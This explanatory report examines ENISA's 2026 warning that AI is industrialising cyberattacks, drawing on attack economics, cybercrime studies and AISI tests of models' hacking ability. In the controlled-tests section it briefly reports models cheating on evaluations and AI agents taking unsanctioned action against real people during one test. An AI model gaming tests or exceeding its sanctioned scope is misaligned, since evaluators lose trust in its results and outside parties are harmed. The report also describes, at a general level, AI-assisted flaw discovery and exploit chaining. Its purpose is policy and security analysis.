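# ENISA's warning that AI is industrialising cyberattacks

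## What ENISA said in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published its *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union*, which reviews the digital threats facing the EU and how well member states can meet them. The claim that AI is "industrialising" cyberattacks comes from a Euronews story published that afternoon, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026), whose headline attributes it to ENISA. We need to establish what ENISA claimed before we can assess whether AI has made attacks cheaper, more numerous or faster.

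ENISA is an advisory body that neither arrests hackers nor runs the networks it writes about. The EU founded it in 2004 and later strengthened it through the Cybersecurity Act. In the latest edition of the *Threat Landscape*, its regular review of attacks, published in September, ENISA (2026) says it contributes to EU policy, raises trust in digital products through certification schemes, and cooperates with member states and EU bodies. It also thanks Europol, the EU's diplomatic service, and information-sharing groups from the car, aviation and domain-name industries, which gives some idea of how much it depends on information from others.

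The November report is a separate publication on the state of cybersecurity in the Union. It is required every two years by NIS2, the EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in critical sectors. Other bodies contribute to it, including the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board (IICB), which deals with the security of the EU's own institutions and submitted its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The first edition, which the trade publication ComplexDiscovery covered, dates from 2024. The 2026 report is the second, so "has not changed" in it refers only to the period since the 2024 edition.

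### From a flaw to an attack

Much of what ENISA says about AI concerns software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. Suppose a company sells a gateway, the device through which employees log in to their office network from home. A programmer's mistake lets an overlong user name in a login request overwrite part of the gateway's memory, so an attacker can write a user name that makes the device run any command they choose. The mistake may go unnoticed for years.

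Then a security researcher finds the flaw and tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer's staff check whether the report is right, judge how serious the flaw is and decide how urgent it is compared with other reports. This work is called triage. If the flaw is real, the engineers write a patch, a software update that removes it. The researcher and manufacturer usually agree to keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready and then announce both together, which is called coordinated disclosure. The flaw also gets its own number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that people in different companies can be sure they are talking about the same one.

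The announcement helps attackers as well as customers. By comparing the old code with the patched code, attackers can often find the mistake and write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to do something the gateway's owner did not allow. The patch protects only the customers who have installed it. Some will stay exposed for a long time, because updating a gateway cuts off remote workers for a while and somebody has to approve that.

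Specialists use the term "n-day" for a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere. If a criminal or spy had found this flaw first and used it before a patch existed, it would have been a "zero-day", so called because the manufacturer has had no days to prepare.

The usual measure of the race between attackers and defenders is the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known exploitation. If the gateway's patch comes out on 1 March and the first known break-in follows on 6 March, the time to exploit is five days. If investigators later find that someone had already used the flaw on 20 February, the figure becomes minus nine, because the exploitation came nine days before the patch.

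Exploiting the gateway only gives the attacker initial access. They still have to find valuable systems, obtain the rights to use them, copy or encrypt the data and, if they want money, get somebody to pay. Many attacks involve no software flaw at all. In phishing, attackers send a message that tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake page. In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, they flood a website with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. AI could therefore transform the search for software flaws while barely changing other kinds of attack, or the reverse.

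### What ENISA says about AI

Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, published the fullest account of the report's language on AI in a Turkish article, *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*. It says ENISA describes AI as a multiplier that raises the capacity to both attack and defend. ENISA adds that advances in AI models are speeding up both the detection and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

In the imaginary gateway example, that covers both finding the mistake and turning it into a break-in. The part about defenders also matters, because a model that can find the overlong-user-name mistake for a criminal can find it for the manufacturer too, before or after the product ships. Which side gains more depends on who looks first and how quickly a fix reaches the people who need it.

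The trade press picked up that last point. In *EU cyber scores look healthy*, a report for the security news site Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) writes that finding a flaw now costs less and that reports of flaws will probably arrive faster than many organisations can check and fix them. The slow steps come after discovery: triage, setting priorities, coordinated disclosure and repair. Because waiting for a manager to approve each patch takes too long, some providers of critical services may have to let machines install patches without approval. But automatic updates can break the systems they are meant to protect, and checking AI-written patches could become another bottleneck. Zorz expects smaller organisations to find all this harder than large ones.

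Zorz also writes that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, "will cut vulnerability discovery from days to hours." This is a forecast, and the article gives no measurement to support it. The article does not attribute the sentence to ENISA, and Zorz does not always separate summary of the report from commentary. The estimate is therefore better read as an informed journalist's interpretation than as an agency finding.

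Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, written for the Irish site TechCentral, gives a wider list of uses. According to the article, criminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages and to fake audio and video of real people. They use automation to find vulnerabilities more quickly and to develop malware, and generative AI to build websites that trick visitors into downloading malware or falling for an impersonation scam. Most of these uses rely on deceiving people rather than on flaws in code. Kitson gives no figures for how often criminals do these things, how much better the new phishing works than the old, or what share of attacks involves AI.

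AI was also only one of the agency's themes that day. EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reports that ENISA named frontier AI models alongside a run of cyber incidents in refrigeration systems. Juhan Lepassaar, the agency's executive director, said both showed "the need for timely information sharing and coordination." Lepassaar also spoke to the news agency AFP in Brussels, where he presented the report. Tuoi Tre News' version of the AFP story, *After fridge hacks, home appliances could be next, warns EU cyber chief* (2026), covers his comments on supermarket fridges, the price of security and the duty of manufacturers to build safe products, but does not mention AI.

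### The threat level

The report's overall verdict is a single word. ENISA rates the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial," and according to Zorz the rating covers the two years to July 2026 and is the same as in the previous assessment. (Translation has blurred it a little. Anadolu Ajansı put the Turkish for "high" in its headline, while Magenta (2026), in *ENISA*, an article for the Italian site Eunews, kept the literal "sostanziale.")

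According to EconoTimes, "substantial" means that organisations may be targeted directly or breached through recently discovered vulnerabilities. It also means that serious disruption is a realistic possibility for EU institutions and for the organisations in critical sectors that NIS2 covers, which the directive calls "essential and important entities". The rating describes external threats and is separate from the report's index of national capacities, which accompanied the more positive finding that the EU's defences have improved.

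ENISA's threat rating is unchanged after two years of rapid progress in AI, but according to Zorz, it does not yet account for AI. ENISA is still evaluating how AI affects the threat and will include it in the rating later. The unchanged rating is therefore not evidence against the claim that AI is industrialising attacks.

It isn't clear how such a rating could leave AI out. If a criminal used a language model to help break into a hospital in 2025, that break-in presumably still counts in the assessment like any other. Most likely, ENISA rated the threat it observed and made no separate adjustment for AI, up or down. If so, the rating would reflect the effects AI had already had on attacks by July 2026, but not later ones.

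Two other features of the rating make its unchanged level very weak evidence either way. First, the rating is coarse: its definition covers what may happen and to whom, but not what an attack costs to mount or how many attackers there are, so attacks could become much cheaper without changing the level. Second, the rating covers too little of the recent period. Zorz dates the arrival of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that the article treats as a marked advance in this field, to early 2026, so only the last few months of the two years could reflect it, and only if attackers had access to it or to something comparable. The rating does not cover the autumn, when the refrigeration attacks took place.

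### The headline and the agency's wording

These accounts support one half of the Euronews headline better than the other. If Anadolu Ajansı has translated ENISA fairly, the agency wrote that better models speed up finding and exploiting flaws, which is close to the headline's "shrinking the time for exploitation". The phrase "industrialising cyberattacks" goes further than that.

In Help Net Security, Zorz writes that "Frontier AI is industrializing vulnerability discovery," rather than attacks, and the sentences that follow are all about finding, checking and repairing flaws. ENISA had already addressed this subject in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), published on 7 July 2026, which gives a first set of recommendations to help national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers cope with "machine-speed threats." A summary by CISO Community,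 a Dutch network for security managers, *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026), gives the central idea as frontier models "compressing the vulnerability management lifecycle." That lifecycle runs roughly from discovery to patch, as it did for the gateway flaw, while an attack involves more steps.

Only the Euronews headline has ENISA saying in November that AI is industrialising attacks as a whole. The accounts by Anadolu, Zorz, Kitson, Magenta and EconoTimes contain no such statement from the agency. ENISA may have used the phrase in the report or at the launch, but a headline alone is weak evidence that a public agency made so broad a claim. One can attribute to ENISA, with some confidence, the narrower claim that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders and speeds up the finding and exploiting of flaws.

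Euronews' own summary beneath the headline is closer to this than the headline is. It describes AI as "creating opportunities for both better defence and attack." The German edition's title first had the same meaning as the English one, but a little over two hours after publication it had become Euronews' *ENISA-Chef warnt nach Kühlschrank-Hacks* (2026), "ENISA chief warns after fridge hacks," with household appliances as the next possible target. The French, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Hungarian editions also switched to fridges and appliances. These changes show how much the newsroom chose what ENISA had "said." They don't show that the first headline was wrong, since editors change titles to attract readers and fridges are more vivid than exploitation times.

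Still, the headline's "industrialising cyberattacks" is fair shorthand if machines come to find and exploit ways into systems quickly and at low cost, because both steps are central to many of the most damaging intrusions. With the phishing, fake websites and malicious software on Kitson's list, AI is involved in several stages of an attack at once.

A claim about "cyberattacks" in general includes DDoS attacks, which a breakthrough in finding vulnerabilities affects much less than it affects espionage or extortion. ENISA attributes the largest number of incidents to activist hackers, and Kitson notes that they often rely on DDoS attacks and generally cause little damage. Flooding a transport company's website with traffic does not require a new flaw in that website. Flaws can still matter indirectly, because the traffic often comes from hijacked machines.

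### Cost, volume and speed

In this report, "industrialising" means using automation to carry out a stage of an attack cheaply, repeatedly and at scale. ENISA's warning can therefore be tested by looking at cost, volume and speed. ENISA does not group its claims under these three headings, but each claim fits under at least one of them.

Cost is what an attacker spends to get a given result, including skilled people's time, computing and failed attempts. Zorz's remark that finding a flaw costs less is about cost at the first stage only. Volume is how often something happens. Flaws found, phishing messages sent, break-ins attempted and break-ins that succeeded are separate counts, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in another. Speed is elapsed time. The best-known measure is the time to exploit, but the time between a break-in and the theft of data also measures speed, at a later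 stage.

One of the three can change without the others. If AI cut the cost of finding the gateway's flaw from a month of an expert's salary to a few hundred euros of computing, the effect would depend on whether criminals had been short of usable flaws. If they had, more break-ins should follow. If they already knew of more unpatched gateways than they had the staff to attack, cheaper discovery would lower their costs but leave the number of victims about the same.

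The number of attacks can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Anadolu Ajansı reports that ENISA still sees ideology as the main motive behind incidents and thinks geopolitical events shape them. A war or an election can therefore double the number of DDoS attacks in a month even if attackers' tools have not improved.

Developing exploits faster can let attackers break into more systems, because defenders take time to patch. Many more gateways are still unpatched a day after a patch is released than six weeks after, so an attacker who has an exploit by then can break into more of them on the same budget. The size of this effect depends on how fast customers patch. If nearly all of them updated overnight, attackers would gain little from saving five weeks of work.

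Automation is also older than today's AI models. Self-spreading worms, ready-made phishing kits and networks of hijacked machines for rent made parts of an attack cheap and repeatable long before chatbots could write code. Finding industrial methods among criminals therefore does not prove that AI is responsible. Better evidence would be a change in cost, volume or speed at a time when AI became able to cause it, preferably with some sign that attackers were using it. A steep rise in known vulnerabilities would need careful interpretation, because manufacturers and researchers are searching with the same models as criminals, and the flaws they find and fix first also add to the count.

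## Why AI could make attacks cheaper and more numerous

ENISA explains the reasoning behind its warning most fully in its July 2026 paper on frontier AI. The first internal draft dates from 4 May, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On 8 May ENISA sent a version to two European networks, the CSIRTs Network of national incident response teams and the EU-CyCLONe network of authorities that manage large cyber crises, and it spent the next month incorporating their comments. Its management board discussed the text in mid-June. The agency also thanks industry representatives, open-source developers and academics.

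The paper therefore reflects what people who deal with incidents were worried about that spring. It is one-sided because ENISA, while acknowledging that AI can improve security, chose to write about the immediate and medium-term challenges. Several of its figures come from the blogs of security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. ENISA also announces seven "structural challenges" and then lists eight, which suggests haste. The mechanisms the paper proposes are more useful than its figures, because readers can check whether each would make attacks cheaper, faster or more numerous.

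### How AI could help attackers

ENISA wrote in July that "vulnerability discovery is becoming increasingly industrialised", using the headline's word only about finding flaws. Its claim is about marginal cost, the cost of finding one more flaw. A human expert who has spent weeks on one program needs weeks more for the next, whereas a model can search many programs at once for the price of the computing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Mythos, given a short instruction, reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit.

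Finding flaws at lower cost matters more if attackers can combine minor ones. One flaw may reveal a little about how a system is set up, and another may give a user slightly more rights than intended. Security teams tend to fix such flaws last, but an attacker who combines several can still gain control. Working out which ones fit together used to take a specialist. ENISA quotes CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, which says that the new models can do this and that it is "what turns a list of individual flaws into a working attack." If so, security teams that rank each flaw's severity separately will underestimate the risk.

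Patches help attackers too, as the gateway example showed. But turning a patch into an exploit took skill and time, which protected customers who were slow to update. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI is removing this protection. They add that a patch can point to similar mistakes nearby. In 2025, days after Microsoft announced a patch for its file-sharing tool SharePoint, Chinese state hackers began attacking through a similar flaw that was still open. Murphy and Stone don't suggest that the hackers used AI, but models are well suited to looking for near-copies of a known mistake.

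In many large organisations, a committee has to approve changes to live systems. ENISA argues that such a committee cannot authorise a response in the few minutes an automated attack may allow, a problem it calls the "authority gap". The organisation then stays exposed even if a patch exists and its engineers know how to install it.

The committees exist for good reason, though. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its 29,000 customers. It corrected the mistake in 79 minutes, according to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, but recovery took days because staff had to restart each affected machine by hand. Approval is only one cause of delay. Murphy and Stone recount how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through a flaw that had been public for two months. Equifax had begun patching at once and finished within days, but its staff had missed an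 old web application, so faster approval would not have helped.

ENISA argues that checking AI-written patches would become a bottleneck even if nearly all the reports of flaws were correct, because there would be so many. False reports make the queue longer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can produce a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Attackers could also slip new flaws past overworked maintainers by disguising them as fixes. The queue keeps an exploit useful for longer, although it does not reduce what an attacker spends on it.

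The last mechanism ENISA describes is entry through a trusted supplier, in which malicious code arrives inside an ordinary update or an open-source component. One break-in at the supplier can reach all its customers, which spreads the cost of the attack over many victims. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), a game-theory study of AI in cybersecurity, adds that defenders cannot stop this spread by warning one another, because it happens automatically, and that warnings help only against what the attackers do next. This is ENISA's weakest argument, because the agency says that such attacks are increasing but does not explain why AI would make them cheaper. Presumably a model can search a supplier's systems for weaknesses as easily as anyone else's.

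### When an attack pays

For criminals who want money, an attack pays when the chance of success times the gain is greater than the cost:

p × G > C

Suppose a criminal has a 1% chance of getting 2,000 euros out of a small accountancy firm, so each attempt is worth 20 euros on average. If an attempt costs 100 euros, mostly for skilled people's time, the criminal loses 80 euros on average and leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to 5 euros, each attempt earns 15 euros on average. The firm's defences and money haven't changed, but it is now worth attacking, and so are thousands of others like it.

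*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the same condition from the defender's side, with attacks becoming unprofitable once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − C/G. The accountancy firm therefore has to block more than 95% of attempts if each costs the attacker 100 euros, and more than 99.75% if each costs 5 euros. It blocks 99%, so attacking it is unprofitable at 100 euros an attempt but profitable at 5 euros.

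This way of thinking long predates language models. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that cost is the main limit on attackers, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. That would explain why most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

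There is evidence that cost held attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reasoned that if exploits are expensive to develop, mass attackers should be slow to exploit new flaws, prefer easy ones and use only one per version of a program. They found this pattern in data on two million attack signatures. If expense was the reason, cheaper exploits should lead attackers to exploit new flaws sooner and be less selective.

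Small organisations have also gained some protection from using less common software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) compares the profit from all the victims of an exploit with the one-off cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on the popular one. In an invented example, 1,000 dental practices use the same booking program, and an attacker can expect to make 15 euros from each. An exploit that cost 40,000 euros to develop would lose the attacker 25,000 euros, but if AI cut that cost to 4,000 euros, the attacker would make a profit of 11,000 euros.

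Cheap models could also let attackers study each victim individually. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the former energy company Enron for sensitive information. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and raised fewer false alarms. But the search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the older tool. In 2025, AI was therefore worth using only if the extra secrets were valuable enough to cover the difference. The researchers expected this to change as prices fell.

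Murphy and Stone consider what this means for what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Such organizations are common. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These companies have often escaped attack because there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. AI weakens that protection by doing some of the attackers' work and letting less skilled people do the rest. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to hide the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers, which would lower the risk of arrest.

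*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype of extortion software run by a language model. One complete run used about 70 cents' worth of model time, and the paper predicts that victims once too small to be worth attacking will become profitable. The 70 cents does not include the cost of collecting a ransom, laundering it or avoiding arrest.

### Cybercrime before AI

Cybercrime had developed well beyond worms and phishing kits before chatbots became available. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues found underground forums selling virtually every part of a criminal business, from hijacked computers and stolen cards to people who solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In their example, a spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter gets the accounts, web hosting and payment processing from specialists.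 Criminals can also rent a complete service, known as cybercrime as a service, and those who already do so save little by using a model that writes code. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues wrote that cybercrime had "itself become industrialised", with tedious maintenance jobs going to poorly paid contractors.

Getting the money out is harder to automate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful for only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limited this kind of theft. Suppose that thieves in the first example spend 40 of the 100 euros on mules and rented servers, and 60 on technical work. Even if AI did all the technical work for nothing, an attempt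 would cost 40 euros and bring in 20.

Ransomware partly avoids this obstacle because the victim pays the criminal directly. Carlini and colleagues list its low cash-out cost among the reasons for its popularity. The objection therefore applies strongly to stolen bank passwords but less to ransomware, which is probably the form of crime that businesses and hospitals fear most.

Growing a criminal business is difficult in other ways. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats gangs as start-ups that face barriers to entry, bottlenecks and eventually a saturated market. Gangs cannot raise money from investors and must pay for new products out of profits. The researchers' blog post on the paper, *Cybercrime gangs as tech startups* on Light Blue Touchpaper, compares this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall."

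*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the best empirical challenge to the idea of an AI crime wave. It studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled criminals used AI much as other programmers do, to check errors and look things up. Beginners got less from it than from ready-made scripts. AI made more difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

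These findings cast doubt on claims that AI had already turned amateurs into capable hackers. But the study covers the ordinary criminal underground, not states or serious organised crime, which are best placed to use an advanced model. It also appeared in March 2026, before the release of Mythos. Hughes and colleagues regard the dull work of administration, customer service and cashing out as a key barrier to growth, and they note that legitimate companies are building AI tools for such work. Criminals may therefore gain more from using AI for these tasks than for hacking.

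Turning a flaw into a usable attack also takes much more work. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, who all have ties to security or compliance companies, separate the cost of generating suspected flaws from the cost of confirming them. If a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws for 1,000 euros, an expert's time to check each one costs 40 euros, and one in ten is real, then each real flaw costs 410 euros, and would still cost 400 if the model were free.

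Mythos weakens this objection because it does some of the checking itself by testing its own guesses. Pesoli and colleagues also object that attackers often have easier ways in than exploiting software flaws, and this objection holds up better. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, stolen or misused passwords in 22% and phishing in 16%. Cheaper exploits would make software flaws a more attractive way in, but a criminal who already has a working password doesn't need an exploit.

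### The same tools in defenders' hands

Software makers use the same models, which may or may not cancel out the attackers' gains. This is a question about the offence-defence balance, meaning how much each side has to spend to overcome the other. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a literature review from a Georgetown University research centre, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It also lists 44 ways AI might change the balance and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

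Much of the argument that AI favours attackers rests on their tolerance of failure. They need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. If a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, as Carlini and colleagues observe, the attacker loses only a tenth of the gains. A hospital cannot accept a security tool that shuts down the wrong machine one time in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because the tools lack standard quality checks.

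AI attackers have not always outperformed AI defenders in head-to-head contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems under time pressure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) says that across 23 of these contests, the defending agents patched 54.3% of flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the systems running or prevent every intrusion. The researchers interpret this as near-parity. That is a little generous, because 23 contests could easily miss a real difference. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that attackers are bound to win.

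In the long run, whether AI favours attackers or defenders may depend on how much both sides search for flaws. Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra investment helps attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 5 at random, the attacker will probably have about 5 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have about 25, and if each finds 95, about 5 again. By increasing how much both sides search, AI could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

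The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, expects roughly this sequence. It thinks frontier models will probably strengthen resilience eventually, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator. But in June the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

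The example assumes that the program stays the same and that its maker fixes every flaw it finds. But new code brings new flaws, and attackers adapt to each defence. Bono includes this adaptation in a model where the chance of a breach is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. With invented strengths of 1 for the attacker and 9 for the defender, the chance is 10%. If AI doubles the attacker's strength, the chance rises to 18%. If AI then doubles the defender's strength, it returns to 10%. But if the attacker learns to evade half of the defender's added strength, it rises to about 13%.

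Bono thinks defenders could only partly escape this by using AI on their own systems, because they have to fix each flaw they find without breaking anything, while attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Sharing information about attacks is more effective in the model, because a warning from one place helps defenders watch many others. But everyone benefits from such warnings whether or not they contribute, so companies have reason to spend too little on them. These results are theoretical, and Bono does not estimate how large the effects are in practice.

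Mosk's study compares a group of mostly large US technology companies that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms, which the terms of service shut out. Anthropic gave the US-dominated group access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Compared with the excluded firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

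That share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody had exploited, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did, and there was no sign that the extra disclosures had helped attackers. But the defenders had a head start because they were using a model that was not generally available. ENISA's July paper suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may catch up with it within 9 to 12 months, and the same companies could then face attackers with similar tools.

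They are also the companies best able to cope. Mosk could see when they released fixes but not when their customers installed them, so the study cannot show how much safer those customers became.

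## Controlled tests of AI hacking ability

How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on how much of the work a model can do without an expert. Researchers study this by giving models hacking tasks on test systems. Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023.

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

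The simplest test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes puzzles at four levels, from those a data analyst might solve to those that usually require more than ten years' experience in security. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

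Other tests use known flaws in real software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, describes the main ones. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if it no longer happens in the patched version, which checks that the model used the right flaw.

Causing a crash is only an early step towards a working attack, so ExploitBench gives up to 16 points for how far the model gets with each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Full marks require an exploit that lets the attacker run any code there. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives no credit for partial progress. It estimates that only 60 to 70% of those flaws permit a full exploit, so a score of about 65% would be close to perfect.

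Most of these tests give the model a description of the flaw. A good score therefore shows that the model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, as attackers did after the gateway's patch came out, but not that it would have found the flaw itself. The model's training data may also include discussions of the older flaws, in which case part of the score comes from memory.

Tests on simulated networks, which researchers call cyber ranges, come closest to a real intrusion. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the model completes.

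People choose the target, write the instructions and connect the model to the network, but nobody helps the model during these runs. The main limit is on computing, which AISI measures in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit is usually 2.5 million or 50 million tokens for a puzzle and 100 million for a range.

Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. According to Epoch AI, most tests score a single attempt, but OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts works. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time would score 93% on it under OpenAI's rule. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who will get caught after the first failure.

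Models sometimes solve a test in a way its designers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating undermines a puzzle meant to test a particular skill, but it matters less in a simulated break-in, because real attackers can also take any route they find. Even there, a shortcut that exists only in the test would inflate the score. During a routine AISI evaluation, AI agents also went beyond the test and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

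### How fast the models are improving

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress over time by converting a model's successes and failures on the puzzles into a "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate drops below 80%. To find how long each puzzle takes an expert, AISI timed people on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

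The figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. This is how long an expert would need for a task, and the model may take more or less time. The figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, and the reverse.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

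Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from the work of METR, a non-profit that measures models on general software tasks. The human times are a weaker point because experts guessed how long the longest puzzles take. If they guessed wrong, the curve would have the wrong slope.

Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did so well that the puzzles could no longer measure the limits of their ability. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the results don't show how much harder a puzzle it could solve. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

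Even this understates the models' abilities, because AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, while attackers can use as many as they can pay for. AISI keeps the limit low to compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Recent models also gain more from extra computing than older ones did, so the choice of limit affects how fast AI appears to be improving.

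### Claude Mythos and its rivals

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved any before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

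Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. The test showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first.

About three weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. That conclusion was reasonable, but ten runs are too few to rank two models this close together. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

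People who disagreed about Mythos were sometimes talking about different versions, because Anthropic changed the model between tests. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several older tests did not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Most of these tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws, because the best models had already nearly mastered every good test of that skill.

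Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. In its system card, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic described it as "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview" on exploit development and similar skills. Results on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete an operation from start to finish, are consistent with this. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and the less specialised Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. The developers reported these figures themselves, but the security company Irregular, which made the test, told Epoch AI that they are comparable.

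### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal planted by its designers. AISI therefore built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not yet published such a comparison with other companies' models, so the result does not show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

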